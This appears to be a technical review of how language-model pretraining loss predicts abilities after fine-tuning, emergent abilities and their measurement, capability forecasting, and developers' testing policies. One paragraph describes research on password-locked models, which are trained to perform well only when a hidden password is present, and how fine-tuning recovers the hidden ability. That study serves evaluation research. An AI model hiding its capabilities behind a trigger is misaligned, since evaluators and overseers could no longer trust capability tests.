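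The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B it began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to show it. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900 per parameter. The finding is a good reason to test heavily trained small models after fine-tuning, but not yet a reason to expect harm in large ones.

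### Weight decay

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a higher loss leading to a better final model. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant, which developers commonly set to 0.1. In the two-parameter example, weight decay would favour a = b = 1 over a = 10, b = 0.1, because both fit equally well but the second has a much larger parameter.

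Han and colleagues trained models with different constants and then fine-tuned them on six sets of reasoning problems. They compared the constant that gave the lowest held-out loss with the one that gave the best average result after fine-tuning:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Constant with lowest loss | Constant with best fine-tuned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
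| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longest-trained group, constants of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats per token. The two models with higher losses both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with the lowest loss. By the constants given earlier for the web corpus C4, a rise from 2.609 to 2.706 is about what discarding 70% of the training text would cause, so a developer choosing by loss would have rejected the model with the highest loss.

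Han and colleagues suggest several reasons for the benefit of more weight decay. With more of it, simple classifiers could identify a text's sentiment and topic more accurately from the network's internal representations. The attention matrices, which determine how the network combines information from different tokens, became simpler. The gap between training loss and held-out loss shrank. The experiments don't establish which of these changes, if any, caused the better results.

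Higher weight decay still helped when Han and colleagues varied the pretraining learning rate and the main fine-tuning settings. Overall, though, models with lower loss tended to get better results. Each group had at most ten models, none with more than 4 billion parameters, and the researchers accept that a much lower loss may matter more in very large or heavily trained models.

### Chess models and reinforcement learning

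Shen, Li and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about loss in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They trained language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every correct move in a puzzle. The main analysis covered 36 runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

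Pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles a model solved at the first attempt after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was −0.93 at 10^16 operations of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10^20. With 36 models, a typical model is about four places out of order at −0.93 and one or two places at −0.99.

The figure of −0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the smallest models' scores were extrapolated. For each run, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute, and used that line to estimate the score at 10^20 operations. Given their batch sizes and length limits, the smallest models used less than 10^19. In a more convincing test, they left out one run at a time and predicted its actual scores from the others. The typical error was 1.0 percentage points using the measured loss,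 and 1.9 when the loss also had to be forecast from model size and data. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter models, the error rose to 4.8 points.

Loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to loss explained 70% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning alone, compared with 98% after reinforcement learning at 10^20. After fine-tuning alone, loss predicted success within 16 attempts better than success on the first attempt. This fits the idea of coverage, that pretraining determines which good moves a model can find by sampling, and reinforcement learning makes many of them its usual choice.

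Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on mathematics. They used 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, and the versions with lower loss did better after reinforcement learning.

### Whether a constant recipe explains the difference

All the chess models used the same kind of data, learning-rate schedule, batch size and weight decay (0.1). Only the number of parameters and the amount of text varied, so any fall in loss came from greater scale and was accompanied by whatever else scale improves. Han and colleagues changed weight decay, which can make a model easier to fine-tune while raising its loss. The chess models' constant training recipe is therefore a good explanation for the conflict between the two studies, but it is an inference, because Shen and colleagues did not vary weight decay. Training chess models with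 different weight decay would test this directly, and would take fairly little compute with models this small.

A constant recipe can't explain the conflict with Springer and colleagues, because their small models also shared a recipe and those trained on the most text still did worse after fine-tuning. One likely reason for the conflict is that chess pretraining and chess puzzles are very similar, with the same 81 symbols and the same rules, while the linear network's performance suffers only when the new task differs from the old one. Shen and colleagues also measured only performance at chess, whereas much of the damage from overtraining was to abilities that fine-tuning did not train.

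The length of training may also matter. The chess corpus had 54 billion tokens and each model was trained on its share once, so no model in the main analysis can have been trained on more than about 2,600 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-parameter model on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

The type of later training may also explain the difference. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately to saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered its average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. This can only be part of the explanation, since the chess models were also fine-tuned.

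Bansal and colleagues also varied the training data. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the original 50 billion made reinforcement learning much more effective on the MATH problems. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters without the extra data raised scores before and after reinforcement learning, but did not increase the gain from it. The researchers did not test loss as a predictor, but across the three combinations of model and data, base models with higher pass@k on MATH generally also had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

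A developer can reasonably rank models by loss when they differ only in size and moderately in how long they were trained. If the weight decay or data changed, or a training run was very long, giving each model the same short post-training and comparing the results is safer.

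## Abilities that appear suddenly as loss falls

Loss usually falls smoothly as models get larger and train for longer, but scores on a particular task may stay at chance across several model sizes and then rise quickly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. Some of these jumps come from the rule that turns a model's probabilities into a score. Others persist when researchers change the rule, and are harder to explain and forecast.

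### A ten-token answer

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. This equals e^(−10 × loss), where the loss is in nats per token of the answer.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss on the answer | All ten correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
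|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.0001 | 5.9 |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Down to the row for 0.95, each row has about half the loss of the one above. If each halving took ten times as many parameters, and the top row were a model with 100 million parameters, the ability would seem to be missing at 1 billion and appear at around 10 billion, even though the model doesn't change abruptly at that size.

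Small tests make the jump look sharper. The model in the second row is nearly 100 times as likely as the model in the top row to answer a question correctly. But on a test of 100 such questions, it would still score zero about a third of the time, while the model in the top row would almost certainly score zero.

The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to get any token of any problem wrong. But a model could also get 80% of its tokens right by solving 80% of the problems perfectly and getting every token wrong in the rest, and it would then score 80% rather than 11%. Real models are somewhere in between, so their scores may rise more gradually than the table suggests.

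### Wei and colleagues' definition by model size

The term became popular through Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their graphs, scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. They collected examples from many earlier papers, including these:

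| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Solving mathematics word problems better with a chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
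| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last example shows why people found these jumps unsettling. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same basic design and objective, later succeeded through scale alone.

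Model size is a poor predictor of when an ability appears. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues reported these cases and warned that no ability has a fixed threshold of scale.

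"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated the main objection, that all-or-nothing grading can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. The paper accepted that grading can have this effect but considered it an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

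### The argument that the metric causes the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned that objection into predictions. If a model's loss per token falls as a power of its size, a score that requires every token in a string to be right will appear to jump. Counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs should instead give a smooth curve, and so should testing small models on enough questions to measure very low success rates.

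They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above zero, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the ten-token calculation implies.

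They then found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench occurred under two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If most results do, most jumps would occur under them anyway.

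The most persuasive experiment, by Schaeffer and colleagues, created sudden jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

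Their conclusion was narrower than the title suggests. They wrote that some claimed jumps are artefacts, but explicitly did not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. They also discussed a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that text contains many separate skills, which a network learns one at a time. Learning one skill barely changes the average loss, as the previous section explained, so the loss could then fall smoothly while thousands of abilities appear abruptly at different times.

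### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, saving a version about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models shared the same architecture, tokenizer and corpus, which had four English tokens for every Chinese one.

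The researchers tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language. At a given loss, models of different sizes had nearly the same scores. On eight datasets, covering trivia, everyday situations, reading comprehension and pronoun reference, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three large models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats per token, then improved steadily. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four.

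Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. This explains why the model size at which an ability appears keeps changing. Using the constants given earlier for the web corpus C4, a model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 5 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, while one trained on 3 trillion tokens needs only 2 billion. These numbers are only an illustration, since Du and colleagues used a different corpus. The definition also fits the finding that Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU.

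They then tested whether the metric caused the sudden improvement by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The probability of the correct option still stayed flat and then rose. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25% on every question. A model that always answers "A" with certainty averages 1.5, so it could halve its score by switching to equal probabilities, without learning anything about the questions.

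Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing explains why switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks in the 2023 paper. If that paper divided the score by the number of options, as its low values suggest, then only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing, even though the curve was smooth. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained under a probability-based score.

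This is good evidence that changing the metric does not remove every jump, but Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the two multiple-choice examinations. They scored GSM8K by whether the final answer was exactly right. GSM8K solutions take many steps, so the ten-token effect could account for much of the threshold. The smooth rise in GSM8K scores when models get part of a worked solution, described in an earlier section, supports this explanation.

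The shared threshold of 2.2 is harder to interpret. It does not seem to mark the point where models learn to answer lettered questions, because GSM8K has no letters, and the reading test RACE, whose format is close to MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to their difficulty. The figure can't be applied to other models, because it depends on the tokenizer and the corpus. They also could not check the threshold on other model families, because Pythia, a series of open models, never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate versions.

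### The recall experiment

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found thresholds of the same kind in a small artificial task. Each training sequence mixes segments from several series of points in five dimensions. Within a series, a fixed rotation or reflection turns each point into the next one. A symbol at the start of each segment identifies its series, but the symbols' meanings change from one sequence to the next, so a model can't memorise those meanings.

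In the test, the model is given ten points from each series, then the symbol for one series, which it has to continue. For the first new point, only the symbol identifies the series. For the second, the model can also identify it from the first new point. The error on the first point stayed high for a long time and then dropped sharply, after about 15 million training sequences with one series and about 25 million with five. Predictions from the second point onward improved much earlier.

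Larger models went through these changes after fewer training examples, but the results for four model sizes nearly coincided when plotted against held-out loss. The models began to predict the first point at a loss of about 0.065 and the second at a little over 0.1. In one comparison, the model labelled "tiny" changed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

The experiment measured squared error, which gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing grading can't have caused the jump. There is also direct evidence of a new mechanism. The researchers removed connections from a trained network until only those needed for each prediction remained. Of 32,936 connections, they kept 200 for the first point and 40 for the second, with none in common. The link with Du and colleagues' result is weaker, because the loss here is squared error rather than log-loss, the main model has only 2.4 million parameters,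 and the held-out loss averages over the same kinds of prediction as the test.

Daniels and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, using English-to-Spanish translation. When the prompt gave two examples labelled only "X:" and "Y:", the model's success on the first token of a translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while success on the second token improved more gradually. When they changed the labels to "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap between the two tokens disappeared. The earlier versions could already start a translation but could not work out from the examples that one was wanted. A tester who used only the "X:" and "Y:" labels would have mistaken the point when the model learned to infer the task for the point when it learned to start a translation.

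A model's loss may not determine exactly when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia models of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different times in different runs, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. Runs that differ only in their starting point normally end with almost the same loss, so chance seems to matter too. But the test was a single prompt with one right token, and a slight difference in two tokens' probabilities can change when the right one becomes more likely than the other.

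### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores can be hard to forecast even when they don't jump suddenly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem through the steps of computing accuracy. The tester takes the probability the model gives each option, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share. From the rescaling onwards, the result also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options.

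The loss on the correct option doesn't determine whether a model answers correctly. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, the loss on that option is 0.92 nats. The model's answer is right if the wrong options get 0.2 each, and wrong if one of them gets 0.6. Accuracy can even fall as the loss on the correct option falls. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 0.02 and the most tempting wrong option 0.01, with most of its probability on text that isn't an option at all. A larger model is better at recognising the kind of answer the question calls for, and gives the same two options 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct option has fallen by 0.69 nats, but the answer has changed from right to wrong.

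The paper measured this on 12 benchmarks with five families of open models. For each question, it computed the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. It exceeded 0.75 for only about 40% when the probabilities were rescaled so that the options summed to 1, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The metrics ranked in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the results.

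The Brier score did not help, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper, which used the Brier score as its example of a continuous metric that makes progress smooth and predictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't help either, because there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the answer, depending on whether either was close to the correct option in probability.

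A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, so such predictions may be possible. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and it is still unclear whether anyone can usefully extrapolate the probabilities of wrong options. The two-step forecasts described earlier start from the loss on the correct answer alone, so they avoid this problem only where the probabilities of wrong options change in a regular way.

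### Which jumps a better metric removes

A better metric removes a jump if the model was improving all along but the score didn't reflect it. Scoring long answers without partial credit most clearly hides gradual improvement, and pass marks such as the cutoff for reconstructed images have the same effect. If each problem has exactly one acceptable answer, a tester can check for hidden improvement directly, because the chance of sampling that answer is e raised to minus its total loss. This calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent. If the average chance across the problems was rising steadily in models that scored zero, the jump came from the measurement.

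When the underlying probability or error stays flat and then changes, a finer metric only shows the jump in more detail. This happened with the probability of the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval and with the squared error in the recall task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures of a network's internal state.

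On multiple-choice tests, measuring the correct option's share of the probability turns a sudden switch from wrong to right into a gradual change, but the change may still be irregular because the share also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In the translation example, by contrast, a clearer prompt removed the gap.

Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly also depends on the scale of the axis. A success rate that rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and looks like a jump on a linear one. Both plots are accurate, but for planning it matters more whether someone who had only the first three figures could have predicted the last.

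A smoother graph also doesn't make the ability more gradual for the person using it. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number gains nothing when the average number of wrong digits falls from six to two. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, since what matters for a dangerous ability may be whether a model can complete the whole task.

### Seeing a jump in advance

If small models occasionally succeed, the simplest way to detect this is to sample many more answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced a method called PassUntil, which samples answers until one passes. A model that needs 10,000 attempts on average has a success rate of about 0.01%, far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Measured this way, small models improved consistently with size on tasks where their usual scores hardly changed, and the researchers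 fitted a scaling law to the results.

In the ten-token example, about 7,500 samples per problem would be enough to measure the model in the top row, which is 100 times smaller than the first model to score 11%. But the number of samples needed grows quickly with difficulty, and a program has to be able to check the answers. The method is also useless for multiple-choice questions, where a model that knows nothing succeeds within four attempts on average. Even where the method applies, it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The researchers found some tasks on which success accelerated faster than any standard scaling law allows.

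Snell and colleagues' approach is to fine-tune small models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a higher loss. The more examples they use, the earlier it appears. They describe the score as flat down to a threshold E and then rising in a straight line as the loss falls further, and they fit the threshold with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when an ordinary model will acquire the ability from a prompt alone, they set D to the handful of examples that the prompt contains.

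They fitted the formula to saved versions of OpenLLaMA 3B, which were at or very near chance on four benchmarks, and checked it against the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the actual ones. They then removed the later 3B versions to see how early a forecast could succeed:

| Benchmark | Extra training compute the forecast could span |
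|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Allowing an error of 0.1 nats is generous, because by the C4 constants that is about the difference in loss between models with 3 and 13 billion parameters trained on the same text. Many of the errors were much smaller, but a forecast that only just passed would be of little use. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though forecasts using more and fewer of the saved versions succeeded. The method did succeed in a practical test, where the 3B models alone were enough to predict that OpenLLaMA's second series, trained on different data, would reach its MMLU threshold at a higher loss on C4 than the first.

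Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 0.16%. They expected the ability to appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This forecast is only a demonstration, because testing it would require a much larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and they doubt that their forecasting method would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

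Forecasting two to four times ahead in compute is of limited use, since a new generation of models may use at least ten times as much as the last. The method described earlier, which gives models partial solutions, later spanned a factor of 1,000 on GSM8K, although it forecasts a score and not a threshold. Other methods use a stronger model as a guide. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one of them, rBridge, which weights a small model's loss using a frontier model's written reasoning. This helps developers who are catching up, but a developer building the most capable model has no stronger model to use.

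The most recent approach is to look inside the network for a component that the ability depends on and that forms first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used such precursors to predict when an ability would appear in individual training runs of small models, and recorded each prediction before the data existed. One test, designed to break the method, used an artificial language in which the precursor was useful even without the ability. The precursor formed in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability, so relying on it alone produced ten false alarms. A rule that combined several parts of the mechanism produced none, and it ranked the runs in exactly the order in which they acquired the ability.

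Howe also found that the precursor appeared before the ability in public models from three families. In OLMo-2, the precursor was already present after a billion tokens, before the ability was. The public versions can't be used to test whether the method works for individual runs, because in Pythia the ability appeared at the same token count in every series tested. The study of ten Pythia runs per size found varying times, but for a different task. The method works only if someone has already named the ability and identified its mechanism, so it can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

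## Combining loss with capability tests

Developers can only forecast abilities that someone has already identified, so they have to keep testing a model while it trains. A program can measure held-out loss every few minutes with very little computation, whereas a thorough test of the model's capabilities may take weeks. It therefore makes sense to monitor loss continuously and run task tests at a few points chosen in advance.

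| Step | What loss contributes | What only a task test can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast the run from small models | The expected loss at each stage | Whether small models already succeed now and then |
| 2. Compare actual loss with the forecast | Early warning of faults in data, code or settings | Whether a fault has damaged a rarely used skill |
| 3. Test at set points | A scale for spacing the tests | What the model can do at each point |
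| 4. Test again after post-training | Very little, since loss may rise while ability grows | What the finished model can do for its users |
| 5. Decide | How much further training would lower the loss | Whether the model is useful and safe enough to release |

### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known example of the first two steps. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained in the same way, where C is training compute and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. Each of these models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from the run, and the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code matched the forecast almost exactly.

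OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over the problems and fitted

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The logarithm of a pass rate is undefined when a model never solves the problem, which is probably why OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and published an accurate forecast for the third-easiest. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. This was impressive in 2023, but a forecast of the average logarithm doesn't determine the HumanEval score, which averages the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time, the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%, while the ordinary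 average is 50.5%.

The same report describes a result that nobody forecast. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to say whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A forecast also needs a margin of error. A developer can estimate one by leaving out the largest of the small runs, fitting the curve to the others and comparing the loss it predicts for the omitted run with the actual loss. Any comparison with the main run must also account for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Loss drops noticeably when developers lower the learning rate at the end of a run, and the usual formulas describe finished runs, so a loss measured halfway looks too high. Developers can correct for this by copying the model at each checkpoint and lowering the learning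 rate on the copy during a short extra stretch of training.

### Spacing the tests

A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, should reach a loss of 2.39 nats per token after 12 billion tokens, 2.13 after 188 billion and 2.03 at the end, according to the constants given earlier for the web corpus C4. A developer who tests each time the loss falls by 0.1 nats would run no tests between 188 billion tokens and the end, which is 94% of the training.

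Testing each time compute quadruples avoids this gap, but compute doesn't reflect improvements in data and methods. Testing on set dates catches gains that neither loss nor compute reflects, such as those from better post-training, prompts or tools months after pretraining ended. If earlier models gained an ability near a particular loss, another test is worth adding shortly before the new model reaches that loss.

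Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to testing for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute meant roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic proposed to measure it by tracking capabilities, for example through cross-entropy loss on a test set.

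The calculation inverts a scaling law. If models trained with the old methods follow L = E + k/C^γ, then a new model with loss L has

effective compute = (k / (L − E))^(1/γ)

With the C4 constants (Anthropic's own would differ), γ is about 0.18 for models that balance parameters and data well. For a model like Chinchilla, with a loss of 2.02, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by only 0.033 nats, and a drop of 0.01 nats corresponds to a 46% increase in effective compute. A small change in the text used to measure loss, or in the context length, could therefore trigger a capability test or hide the need for one.

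Post-training causes a worse problem, because a model whose loss rises during reinforcement learning, as Qwen 2.5 3B's did, would seem to have lost effective compute. The three-month rule covered this case.

### What developers' policies require

Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's first year on the policy's update page. One round of tests finished three days late, and Anthropic responded by extending the interval between rounds to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason first or choosing the best of several answers. The policy also required a safety buffer, under which tests should give warning while a dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show that they would give this much warning,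 and it relied on rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident ones.

The failure of the buffer is more serious. When models are tested at every fourfold increase, a sixfold buffer keeps a model from crossing the threshold before the next test. Regular testing doesn't provide that protection if nobody can say how far away an ability is.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its timing rules contain no trigger based on loss or effective compute. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

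- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days.

Effective compute remains only in a footnote about the pace of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, making the scaleup about 81-fold.

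The new rules have the advantage of covering improvements from any source, including post-training. But Anthropic itself judges whether its models are "significantly more capable", whereas the earlier threshold of a fourfold increase was numerical. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

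Other developers began with similar triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Over a hundredfold increase, the compute triggers would produce six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. More recent rules depend more on stages of development. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) lets developers define their own trigger points, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

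### Choosing the tests

For forecasting, a developer needs scores that change gradually, such as the probability of the correct answer, but should base the final decision on whether the model completes the task. A quick check that the model can write sensible text, like the word-completion test in Singularity-Bench, also helps catch a broken scoring program.

Rare successes call for many samples. If a model fails in 400 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.75%, and an attacker could simply keep trying. The usual measure is pass@k, which also estimates how well the model covers good answers. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so testers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

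pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers among 100, pass@10 is 19%.

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that prompts don't bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. The method needs someone who can write good demonstrations, which is a problem for tasks that no person can do.

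Capability tests measure only the abilities that someone thought to test. A developer can look for others by giving the model new, private work from its own offices and recording what surprises the staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did something similar at the research group Epoch AI, trying six models on the group's actual tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that led its own index of benchmark results. Such tasks are slow to grade and the samples are small, but the tasks are unlikely to be in the training data and can reveal weaknesses that a high benchmark average hides.

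### Why tests have to be renewed

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a benchmark can compare models only in the middle of its range, because models that are too weak for it all score 0% and models that are too strong all score 100%. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, the information each question gives about ability is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. This is 0.25 when s is 50% and 0.0099 when s is 1% or 99%, so a test needs about 25 times as many questions to measure ability equally precisely at those extremes.

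A capability test can now go from too hard to too easy within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A developer who began a long training run in March with ARC-AGI-3 as the hardest test could have found it too easy by the end of the run.

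The two November scores differ by almost 30 points because of changes to the software around the model, which don't affect its held-out loss. Reports of a test result should therefore describe the setup, just as reports of a loss should describe the text used to measure it.

Replacement tests are getting more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make. Harder tasks take experts longer to write and to attempt. Developers should start building the next test while the current one still separates their models, and run both on the same models for a while so that scores on the two tests can be linked.

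### Measuring work by agents

An agent that writes software may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Held-out loss is computed on predictions made from the correct preceding text, so it doesn't measure how well the model recovers from its own mistakes. Uncorrected errors also compound over the steps, as they do over the tokens of a long answer.

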